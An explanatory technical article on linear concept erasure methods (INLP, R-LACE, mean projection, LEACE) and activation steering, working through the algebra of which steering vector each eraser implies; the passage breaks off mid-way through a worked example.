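# Deriving Steering Vectors from Linear Concept Erasure

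## Concepts as directions, and two ways of editing them

Concept erasure and steering change a neural network's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it. Erasure removes information about a concept from the network's internal state, so that a classifier given that state should no longer be able to tell, for example, whether a biography is about a man or a woman. Steering shifts the internal state so that a language model writes more cheerfully, less abusively, or about weddings. The linear versions of both techniques treat a concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions.

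Erasure began in 2016 with research on bias in word vectors, and steering in its present form began in 2023 with attempts to control text generators. The two share so much linear algebra that anyone who has run an erasure method might reasonably suppose its output already contains a steering vector.

### Activations, class means and covariance

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the activation and written $x$. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer computes an update from the current activations and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. An edit to $x$ at a middle layer therefore feeds into every later layer and those probabilities.

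A single number in $x$ rarely means much on its own. It is more useful to treat $x$ as a point in space and measure how far it lies along a direction $u$. The inner product $u \cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching entries, gives this measurement. A point has a position along every direction, so one input can lie far along several, such as those for tallness, symmetry and "peak" in an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

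The running example is sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote film reviews from a template with one blank for an adjective and one for a verb, and filled both with either positive words (incredible, enjoyed) or negative ones (horrible, hated). They recorded the model's activation $x$ at the adjective. Each $x$ has a concept label $Z$, equal to 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one.

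The simplest summary of such data is the class mean, the average activation among inputs that share a label:

$$\mu_1 = \mathbb{E}[x \mid Z=1], \qquad \mu_0 = \mathbb{E}[x \mid Z=0].$$

The difference in means, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, is the vector from the mean of the negative points to the mean of the positive points.

Means locate the clouds, and covariance describes their shape. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their own means, so it is positive when the two tend to rise together and zero when neither rises or falls linearly with the other. Writing $\mu$ for the overall mean, the covariance matrix

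$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\big]$$

holds this number for every pair of coordinates, with ordinary variances on the diagonal. The variance of the activations along any unit-length direction $u$ is then $u^\top \Sigma u$. A cloud can be long in some directions and thin in others, and this will matter a good deal later.

One can also take the covariance between the activation and the label, which is a vector with one entry per coordinate. An entry is large when its coordinate tends to be higher in positive reviews than in negative ones. For a label with two values, the covariance equals $p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the share of positive examples, so it points the same way as $\delta$.

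### What "linear" claims

The idea that concepts are directions is older than today's language models and comes from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Mikolov and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". If so, there is a single gender vector, "woman" minus "man", and adding it to "king" gives a vector close to "queen". The modern statement of the idea, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, is from Elhage and colleagues in 2022. The survey counts 2 new papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" that year and 447 in 2025.

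People use "linear representation" to mean several things. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a definition that, according to the survey, has three parts. First, the differences between pairs that vary only in the concept, such as king and queen, lie in a shared subspace. Second, a linear probe can measure the concept. Third, adding a vector can change it. Most of the trouble with erasure and steering comes from the difference between measuring a concept and changing it.

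A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The usual kind, logistic regression, computes

$$P(Z=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}},$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until these probabilities fit the labelled examples as well as possible. Only one number drawn from $x$ affects the prediction, its inner product with $w$. Points where the probe is undecided form a flat boundary, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. So a trained probe also supplies a direction, and it is tempting to call that direction "sentiment".

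Lee and colleagues argue that it only makes sense to say a concept has a direction once we specify the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data. Their best example is a small GPT-style model of the board game Othello, studied by Nanda and colleagues. Linear probes for whether a square held a white or a black piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. An experimenter who tried only the colour labels could easily have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. Some concepts also need more than one direction. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

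### Erasure: making a concept unrecoverable

Erasure began as an attempt to remove sexism from word vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in a 300-dimensional word embedding trained on Google News, the arithmetic that relates "king" to "queen" also relates "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They worried that if a search engine used such vectors to rank web pages, a search for a computer science PhD student would place John's page above Mary's even if the pages were identical except for the names.

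Their remedy needed a gender direction. They took ten word pairs (she and he, daughter and son, and so on), subtracted within each pair, and extracted the direction along which the ten differences varied most, a unit vector $g$. From every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they then removed the component along $g$:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g,$$

where $v$ is the word's vector, and rescaled the result to its old length. This edit is a projection. Afterwards $v' \cdot g = 0$, so "nurse" has no position on the gender axis, either male or female. Words like "mother", which are about gender by definition, kept their gender component.

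The weak point is the choice of $g$, because ten hand-picked pairs may not capture everything in the vectors that correlates with gender. Gonen and Goldberg later found that much of this information remained after the edit. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-picked direction with a test. The edit succeeds when no linear classifier can predict the protected attribute better than by always guessing the most common label, a condition they call linear guarding. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe for the attribute, projects the data so that its product with the probe's weights is zero, and repeats with a new probe trained on the projected data. Their motivating cases were hiring and loan decisions, which should not depend on race, gender or age.

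Interpretability researchers also used erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept, by removing the concept and watching whether the model's behaviour changed. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), which presents an erasure method with an exact formula, gives both fairness and interpretability as reasons for erasure. In both cases, erasure succeeds when the concept is gone. If the concept is gender, the erased vector should ideally have none, so nobody has to decide which gender it should have.

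### Steering: changing the output in a chosen way

Steering has precursors in image generation, where researchers produced smiling faces by shifting a network's internal variables along a direction that corresponded to smiling. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust a language model's activations during text generation. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to search for vectors that would make an unmodified model produce a particular sentence. Both text methods require an optimisation for each new case.

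Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dropped the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs the model once on the prompt "Love" and once on the prompt "Hate", records the activations $h_{+}$ and $h_{-}$ at the same layer, and subtracts. While the model processes some new prompt, the method adds a multiple of the difference:

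$$x' = x + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-}).$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the steering strength, and the experimenters tune it along with the layer. In one of their examples, the unedited model continues the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continues it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Besides improving the model's behavior, they wanted to bring out abilities that they suspected models have but no prompt elicits. For instance, a model trained on text by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians would assign low probability to eloquent mathematics, because its training data contained none, but it might still have the internal mechanisms to produce it.

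A single pair of prompts is a very small sample, so later methods used averages. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) took the mean activation on texts with the desired property and subtracted the mean on a sample of general training text. Many other methods subtract the mean on negative examples instead, which gives $\delta$. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) still describes steering as adding a vector that typically comes from differences between positive and negative examples.

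Steering succeeds when it shifts the generated text in the intended direction. A vector meant to make reviews positive fails if it makes them negative, however much it changes the activations.

### Why erasure looks like a source of steering vectors

Written side by side, the two edits look like close relatives. With $u$ a unit vector, erasing one direction and steering along $v$ with strength $\alpha$ are

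$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = x + \alpha v.$$

If sentiment has a single direction, then $u$ and $v$ both lie along it. Erasure moves every activation to zero on the sentiment axis, and steering moves every activation a fixed distance along the same axis. To steer, someone who has already erased sentiment would only need to keep $u$ and add it with a positive or negative sign.

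There is some evidence for this. Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction by five methods, including the difference in means, the weights of a logistic-regression probe, and a search for the direction that most changes the output when its value is replaced with the value from a different input. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference in means and the probe weights had a cosine similarity of 0.991, where 1 means identical directions. A random direction had a similarity of about 0.005 with either. The least similar pair of methods had a similarity of 0.726. Tigges and colleagues took all five to be noisy estimates of one direction. They used sentiment directions for both purposes, ablating them to measure how much classification worsened and adding negative multiples of them to make an enthusiastic review more negative. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation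 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the same double use in work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal, the behaviour of a chat model that declines a request. Arditi and colleagues added one difference in means at its full length, and rescaled the same vector to get a direction to project out.

But a cosine of 0.991, from adjectives in a template, at the first layer of a small model, is a fact about that data. It is easy to construct a case in which the agreement fails. Suppose an activation has just two entries. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one, let $n$ be something unrelated with mean zero (how far the review's length departs from the average, say), and let

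$$x = (s + n,\; n).$$

The class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so $\delta = (2, 0)$. A perfect probe, however, has weights proportional to $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels $n$ and leaves only $s$. The two vectors are 45 degrees apart, and either could reasonably be called the sentiment direction. Adding the probe's weights to an activation would also shift the second entry, which represents only length.

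Yao and colleagues give the general reason: a displacement and a set of probe weights are both lists of $d$ numbers, but they are different kinds of mathematical object. If we halve the unit of the first coordinate, the first entry of a displacement doubles, while the first weight of a probe must halve to keep the probe's score the same. Treating one as the other requires an assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in activation space, and papers seldom state it.

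### Three questions

An erasure method usually returns a matrix, perhaps with a constant shift. To get a vector from it, one has to work out from the algebra which direction the matrix deletes and along which direction it moves the data. In the two-entry example, a method that projects out probe weights gives a different vector from one that projects out $\delta$. Iterative nullspace projection may delete dozens of directions in turn, and it is far from obvious which of them, if any, to add.

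A probe that works shows that the information is present in $x$, but not that later layers use it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates these two claims. A direction could be excellent for prediction even if moving $x$ along it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

Removing a concept from a model's activations is different from setting it to a desired value. Singh (2025) uses toxicity as an example in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, a master's thesis that connects erasure to steering. Erasing the concept may leave the model unable to distinguish toxic text from harmless text, but it doesn't make the model favour harmless text, and Singh suggests that the model could even produce toxic text more often than before. A developer may be content for the activations to carry no value for gender, but wants every activation to carry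 the value "not toxic".

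## What linear erasure methods guarantee and how they compute it

Erasure methods find their matrices in different ways, but they all aim for activations on which linear probes fail. Their definitions of failure differ slightly. Ravfogel and colleagues judged probes by their accuracy. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) replaced accuracy with cross-entropy, the penalty that logistic regression minimises in training, and required the best probe's penalty to be within a small ε of that of the best predictor that ignores the activation. *LEACE* requires probes to fail under a whole family of penalties, and this condition is the simplest to check.

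### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor gives each activation a score $w \cdot x + c$, and a loss function $\ell$ turns the score and the true label into a penalty. If $w = 0$, the predictor ignores $x$ and gives every input the same score. The lowest average penalty it can then reach is

$$L_0 = \min_c \; \mathbb{E}[\ell(c, Z)].$$

The activations linearly guard the concept if, for every convex loss, no choice of $w$ and $c$ brings the average penalty below $L_0$. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, and so is the hinge loss used to train support vector machines (SVMs), another common linear probe.

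The gap between $L_0$ and the best probe's loss can also measure how strongly activations encode a concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses this gap as its concept score. Linear guardedness corresponds to a score of zero.

Checking every probe under every convex loss would take forever. Fortunately, the *LEACE* paper proves that linear guardedness holds if and only if all the class means are equal, which for sentiment means $\mu_1 = \mu_0$. It also holds if and only if every entry of $x$ has zero covariance with the label. With a two-valued label, the second condition follows from the first because the covariance is $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is zero exactly when $\delta$ is. With more classes, one gives each class $j$ its own label $Z_j$, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and finds

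$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, Z_j) = P(Z_j = 1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid Z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\big).$$

This is zero for every entry and every class exactly when each class mean equals the overall mean.

The proof that equal means imply guardedness needs only Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Take any linear predictor and look at one class, with label $z$ and mean $\mu_z$. Jensen's inequality gives

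$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot x + c,\, z) \mid Z = z\big] \;\ge\; \ell(w \cdot \mu_z + c,\, z).$$

So replacing every activation in the class with the class mean cannot raise the penalty. If every class has the same mean $\mu$, the right-hand side uses the same score, $w \cdot \mu + c$, for every input, as a constant predictor does. No constant predictor can get an average penalty below $L_0$, so averaging over the classes shows that the original predictor can't get below $L_0$ either.

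For the converse, suppose the means differ. With $w = 0$, the best logistic regression assigns every input the probability $p$. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $w$ at that point is $-\mathrm{Cov}(x, Z) = -p(1-p)\,\delta$. Since $\delta$ is not zero, moving $w$ slightly in the direction of $\delta$ lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess.

The theorem covers convex losses. Accuracy is not one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that accuracy falls to chance, and the claim that "no linear classifier can recover the concept" is slightly stronger than what has been proved. Suppose that an activation is a single number, and that 99% of positive reviews sit at $+1$ while the remaining 1% sit at $-99$. Negative reviews are the mirror image. Both means are zero, and a logistic regression trained on this data learns $w = 0$, but a classifier that checks the sign of the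 number gets 99% of the reviews right. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) shows similar two-dimensional cases, in which a few outliers pull a class's mean away from most of its points. Real activations are rarely this extreme, and in the experiments below, equalising the means does reduce linear accuracy to about chance.

For anyone designing an eraser, the useful consequence concerns affine edits. If $r(x) = Ax + b$, then $\mathrm{Cov}(r(x), Z) = A\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, Z)$, so the edit achieves linear guardedness if and only if

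$$A\,\delta = 0.$$

Every method's matrix must send $\delta$ to zero. The designer chooses what the matrix does to everything else, and the methods differ mostly in how much other information they destroy.

### Erasing with trained probes

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) came before this theorem and does not compute $\delta$ at all. Each round projects out the weights $w$ of a freshly trained probe, which means multiplying every activation by

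$$I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rounds stop when new probes do no better than chance. Each probe's weights are perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the product of the matrices is itself a projection. With a two-valued label, each round costs at most one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested their method on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear SVM separated the two groups perfectly before erasure, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of erasure. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions computed from the differences between hand-picked word pairs, such as "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. They concluded that the gender information in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

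The equal-means theorem suggests that a single well-chosen projection is enough to erase a two-valued concept, because there is only one $\delta$ to delete. On this reading, INLP needs dozens because it projects out probe weights, and a good probe's weights usually don't point along $\delta$.

Take the two-entry activation $x = (s + n,\; n)$ again, with sentiment $s$ and review length $n$. Projecting out the perfect probe's weights, $(1, -1)$, turns every activation into

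$$\left(n + \tfrac{s}{2},\; n + \tfrac{s}{2}\right).$$

The first probe can no longer predict sentiment, but the activation still contains it. Sentiment has spread into the second entry, which used to hold only length. A second probe with weights $(1, 1)$ will detect it, and projecting out that direction leaves $(0, 0)$, so INLP has achieved linear guardedness by deleting the whole activation.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues give a geometric account of the same weakness for SVM probes. An SVM is fitted to maximize the gap between two classes of points, so its weights depend mainly on the points at the edges of the classes. Closing the gap can therefore leave most of the points as separable as before. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each further round also shortens the activations, so with enough rounds they shrink to zero.

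Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, dealt with the excess by changing what the projection has to beat. INLP picks a projection that defeats the probe it has just trained. Their method, R-LACE, looks for one that defeats whatever probe comes next. It sets up a game between a predictor, which chooses weights $w$ to lower the loss, and an eraser, which chooses a projection $P$ to raise it:

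$$\min_{w} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k} \; \sum_{i} \ell\big(w \cdot P x_i,\; z_i\big).$$

The sum runs over the training examples, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove $k$ dimensions. The experimenter chooses $k$ in advance, ideally the smallest value that works.

For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to project out the covariance between the activations and the label. This also proves that INLP removes more directions than necessary, because its first step projects out the best regression weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x, Z)$ for centred data, which generally point in a different direction from the covariance.

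"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" gives no formula for logistic regression, so its algorithm, R-LACE, searches for the projection matrix $P$ numerically. Orthogonal projections are hard to search over because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes all such averages. This set, called the Fantope, consists of symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed sum of eigenvalues. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the probe to lower its loss and a gradient step on $P$ to raise that loss. After each round, it moves $P$ to the nearest point in the Fantope.

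R-LACE needed far fewer dimensions than INLP when Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove the subject's gender from short biographies encoded with the language model BERT. A linear classifier initially predicted gender with 99.32% accuracy. Removing one dimension with R-LACE reduced this to 52.48%, slightly below the 53.52% from always guessing the majority gender, while one round of INLP left it at 98.98%. INLP had to remove about 100 dimensions to achieve a similar reduction, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession then fell from 79.14% to 71.94%. With one-dimensional R-LACE, it fell only to 78.86%.

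The search is unnecessary for concepts with two values. At the game's equilibrium the best probe is constant, so by the theorem $P\delta$ must be zero, at least if the probe includes a constant term. Only one orthogonal projection removes a single dimension and sends $\delta$ to zero, and computing it requires only the two class averages.

### Erasing with means and covariances

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed exactly that. Their method, mean projection, removes each activation's component along $\delta$:

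$$x' = x - \frac{\delta \cdot x}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}\,\delta.$$

With two classes, erasure removes the component along one vector, the direction in which the class means differ, so the means become equal. Three classes require two such vectors, and k classes generally require k − 1.

In a rerun of the earlier INLP experiments on GloVe with three classes (masculine, feminine and neutral words), a linear classifier reached 34.14% accuracy after mean projection and 34.9% after INLP. Chance is one third. INLP typically took 10 to 15 projections to reach that level.

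Ravfogel and colleagues reported that erasing gender with INLP made GloVe vectors agree better with human judgements of word similarity, raising the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean projection alone left it at 0.373, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement as INLP when they followed mean projection with some random projections. The extra directions that INLP removes therefore seem to have nothing in particular to do with gender, which is a problem for anyone using INLP to find out what a model does without a concept.

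They also offer a version that uses medians to handle outliers. Any cut through the Tukey median leaves some data points on each side, and the median is chosen to make the smallest number left on a side, over all possible cuts, as large as possible. A few outliers can't move it far. Projecting out the difference between the two medians guarantees a minimum number of misclassifications, so this version does limit a classifier's accuracy. However, the Tukey median is very slow to compute in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

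Spectral removal extends the covariance approach to labels with many values. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) compute the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{xZ}$, which has a row for each entry of the activation and a column for each label. They then apply singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in activation space that covaries most with the labels, then the strongest direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They delete the top $k$ directions from the activations, choosing $k$ by looking for a sharp drop in the covariances. The equal-means theorem gives a cleaner rule, which is to delete every direction with nonzero covariance. With a two-valued label, only one such direction exists, and spectral removal becomes mean projection.

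It is a little odd, then, that Shao and colleagues had to remove two directions from GloVe. Removing the first left a linear classifier's accuracy for gender at 100%, and removing the second lowered it to 50.2%. This may be because the data were not centred. Without centring, a cross-covariance matrix with one column per gender contains the two class means themselves, and its strongest direction may be roughly the average word vector, which is unrelated to gender.

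### LEACE

Mean projection deletes the right direction but can do more damage than necessary. In the two-entry example, $\delta$ points along the first entry, so mean projection turns $(s + n,\; n)$ into $(0,\; n)$. This removes both the sentiment and the length information from the first entry, although the length information could be restored using the second entry, which still records $n$.

LEACE is the affine edit that does this optimally. Among all matrices $A$ and constant shifts $b$, it finds those that solve

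$$\min_{A,\, b} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Ax + b - x \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(Ax + b,\; Z) = 0.$$

In words, it makes the smallest average change that achieves linear guardedness. The *LEACE* paper proves that the solution is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix, and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{xZ}$, the cross-covariance after whitening. The superscript $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. With a two-valued label, $P$ projects onto the line spanned by $W\delta$.

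The LEACE formula has three steps. First, it subtracts the mean from an activation and whitens the result. Whitening removes correlations between features and gives every direction the same variance, so an elongated cloud of activations becomes round. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026), which uses LEACE to locate word-timing information in a speech model, describes whitening as reducing the influence of raw variances and correlations between features. Second, LEACE finds the component of the whitened activation that covaries with the label. Third, it undoes the whitening on that component and subtracts the result from the original activation. If the data is already white and centred, centring and whitening change nothing, and LEACE reduces to ordinary projection. *MidSteer* (2026) states this special case as a corollary.

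Looking at one entry at a time makes it easier to see why whitening gives the smallest change. The new value of entry $i$ should be as close as possible to $x_i$, but it must be a combination of entries that has zero covariance with the label. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is a perpendicular projection if we take "perpendicular" to mean "uncorrelated". Whitening moves to coordinates in which uncorrelated combinations are perpendicular in the usual sense, so an ordinary projection solves the problem there. Because each entry gets its own best approximation, the solution doesn't depend on how we weight errors in different entries. The same formula minimises the average squared change under every measure of length that comes from an inner product. LEACE therefore avoids the unstated assumption about lengths and angles that Yao and colleagues found in many papers.

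When the label is a single number, the formula simplifies. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives the one-dimensional version, which for a two-valued concept and an invertible $\Sigma$ becomes

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\;\delta.$$

In the two-entry example with equally many positive and negative reviews, the fraction is $s/2$. Since $\delta = (2, 0)$, LEACE subtracts $(s, 0)$ and leaves $(n,\; n)$, which removes sentiment and keeps length intact in both entries. The table compares the methods, where $v$ is the variance of $n$.

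| Method | Activation after erasure | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\; 0)$ | $1 + 2v$ |
| Mean projection | $(0,\; n)$ | $1 + v$ |
| LEACE | $(n,\; n)$ | $1$ |

The *LEACE* paper uses nearly the same example, with the entries swapped and $v = 1$. The mean squared change is 2 for the best orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

The condition $A\delta = 0$ fixes what the matrix deletes but leaves open where the surviving data should lie. Earlier researchers had assumed that erasers should be orthogonal projections, because an orthogonal projection moves each point the shortest distance to a given line or plane. However, a different line or plane may be closer to the data on average. In the example, mean projection moves points perpendicularly onto the vertical axis, while LEACE moves them at a slant onto the diagonal, which is closer on average because it runs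 along the cloud. Such a slanted projection is called oblique, and LEACE is oblique except when the covariance lines up with the concept.

On the biographies data, LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance with a small edit, which neither INLP nor R-LACE quite did. Profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and LEACE ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. The difference between LEACE and INLP was larger for parts of speech. With 18 tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations and still left probes above chance, while LEACE reduced them to chance by removing 17.

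One drawback of an oblique projection is that it can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, LEACE sends $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. *LEACE* reports that when a concept was erased at every layer of a language model in turn (concept scrubbing), activations in some models grew until the computation broke down. Blending LEACE's matrix with that of spectral removal fixed this. Both matrices send the cross-covariance to zero, so any blend of them does too.

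The constraint also requires removing a tiny covariance as completely as a large one. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs a case in which the "concept" is itself a vector with as many independent dimensions as the representation. Every direction then has some covariance with the concept, however slight, and the only map that satisfies the constraint sends everything to zero.

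### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees cover only averages over one distribution of inputs. An eraser fitted to film reviews is not guaranteed to work on tweets, or even on a subset of the reviews. Ravfogel and colleagues note that even when a linear probe can't recover gender from a set of biographies as a whole, a probe trained only on the nurses may still recover it. To address this, they trained each INLP probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

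The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. Two classes can share a mean but differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear classifier can detect those differences. After gender was erased from GloVe embeddings, small neural networks still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy under INLP and more than 90% under R-LACE, and nonlinear accuracy after mean projection was 81.6%. Equal means do erase everything if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, because the two distributions are then identical. *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (2026) uses this special case. Methods that target the remaining nonlinear information may still start with a linear eraser, as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does, because approximately matching the distributions does not guarantee equal means.

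The theorem does not cover the layers after the edit, which are also nonlinear. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, a linear probe for an object's spatial extent explained 90% of the variance at the output of an early block. After LEACE, a new probe trained at the same place explained essentially none. But by the end of the next attention sub-layer, where token positions exchange information, spatial extent was nearly as easy to decode as it was without the erasure. The network evidently still had enough information to rebuild a linear representation.

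Guardedness also doesn't determine which value of the concept the erased activations resemble. Adding a constant doesn't change covariance, so $\mathrm{Cov}(Ax + b, Z)$ doesn't depend on $b$. After a successful erasure, one could add the same vector, of any length, to every activation, and linear probes would fail just as completely. LEACE chooses $b$ to preserve the mean only because that makes the edit smallest.

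Ravfogel and colleagues saw an example of this when they applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of face photographs. After they erased "glasses", a linear classifier did less than one percentage point better than guessing the majority class, because the edit had put something like sunglasses on everybody.

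## Which vector each erasure method yields

A linear eraser that deletes one dimension contains two vectors, and they do different jobs. Written out, the edit is

$$r(x) = x - \big(b \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,a,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The vector $b$ is the read direction. Its inner product with the centred activation gives a number, the dose. The vector $a$ is the write direction, along which the activation moves, and the dose determines how far. Steering also moves activations along a fixed vector, so $a$ is the natural candidate for a steering vector. Nothing prevents anyone from adding $b$ instead, and people who steer with probe weights do just that.

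An eraser achieves linear guardedness if and only if its matrix sends $\delta$ to zero, and this determines $a$ almost completely. The matrix here is $I - ab^\top$, and

$$(I - ab^\top)\,\delta = \delta - (b \cdot \delta)\,a.$$

This is zero only if $a = \delta / (b \cdot \delta)$. Every eraser that removes one dimension and achieves guardedness therefore writes along $\delta$, whatever it reads, and has the form

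$$r(x) = x - \frac{b \cdot (x - \mu)}{b \cdot \delta}\;\delta.$$

Any $b$ that isn't perpendicular to $\delta$ works. Mean projection uses $b = \delta$, the only choice that makes the edit an orthogonal projection.

### What LEACE reads and what it writes

LEACE picks the $b$ that makes the edit smallest. Since the edit is always a multiple of $\delta$, its mean squared size is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ times the variance of the dose:

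$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \; \frac{b^\top \Sigma\, b}{(b \cdot \delta)^2}.$$

Rescaling $b$ doesn't change this, so we can fix $b \cdot \delta = 1$ and minimise $b^\top \Sigma\, b$. At the minimum $\Sigma b$ must be proportional to $\delta$, which gives $b \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ when $\Sigma$ is invertible. Calling this vector $w$,

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\;\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

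The whitening formula in *LEACE* leads to the same place. The whitening matrix is $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, and the projection is onto the line through the whitened difference in means, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. Undoing the whitening afterwards means multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ on the left, so the matrix that LEACE subtracts is

$$\Sigma^{1/2}\;\frac{\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\Sigma^{-1/2} \;=\; \frac{\delta\, w^\top}{w \cdot \delta}.$$

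The unwhitening cancels the whitening to the left of $\delta$, and two copies of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ combine into $\Sigma^{-1}$ to the right of $\delta^\top$. Whitening therefore changes how LEACE measures the concept but not the direction in which it moves activations. The covariance correction yields the same steering vector as subtracting the two averages.

The read direction $w$ is an old acquaintance, the linear discriminant that Fisher introduced in 1936. Textbooks usually compute it from the covariance within each class, $S$, rather than the overall covariance $\Sigma$. The direction is the same. The two matrices are related by $\Sigma = S + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$, so

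$$\Sigma\, S^{-1}\delta = \big(1 + p(1-p)\,\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta\big)\,\delta,$$

and $S^{-1}\delta$ is a positive multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no classifier of any kind beats this one. So LEACE does contain a very good probe.

However, a fitted eraser's matrix gives $\delta$ only up to sign and length, since replacing $\delta$ with $-3\delta$ in $\delta w^\top / (w \cdot \delta)$ leaves the matrix unchanged. Recovering the sign and length requires the class means, and subtracting one mean from the other gives $\delta$ without any eraser.

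### A worked example

Suppose activations have two entries and there are equally many positive and negative reviews. The class means are $(0.5,\, 0)$ and $(-0.5,\, 0)$, and within each class both entries have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. Then

$$\delta = (1,\, 0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto (1,\, -0.8).$$

The probe gives the second entry a large negative weight, even though its average is the same in both classes, because the two entries share most of their noise. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first cancels much of that noise and lowers the variance of the score within each class from 1 to 0.36. If the classes are normally distributed, the first entry alone classifies 69% of reviews correctly, and $w$ classifies 80% correctly.

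So $w$ is better to read with. Whether it is any good to add depends on what the rest of the model does with the activation. Suppose a later layer scores sentiment as $m \cdot x$ with $m = (0.5,\, 1)$. Adding a vector $u$ changes this score by $m \cdot u$, an expression that EleutherAI, a research group that helped to develop LEACE, uses in a blog post on additive edits. The two candidates give

$$m \cdot \delta = 0.5, \qquad m \cdot w = 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3.$$

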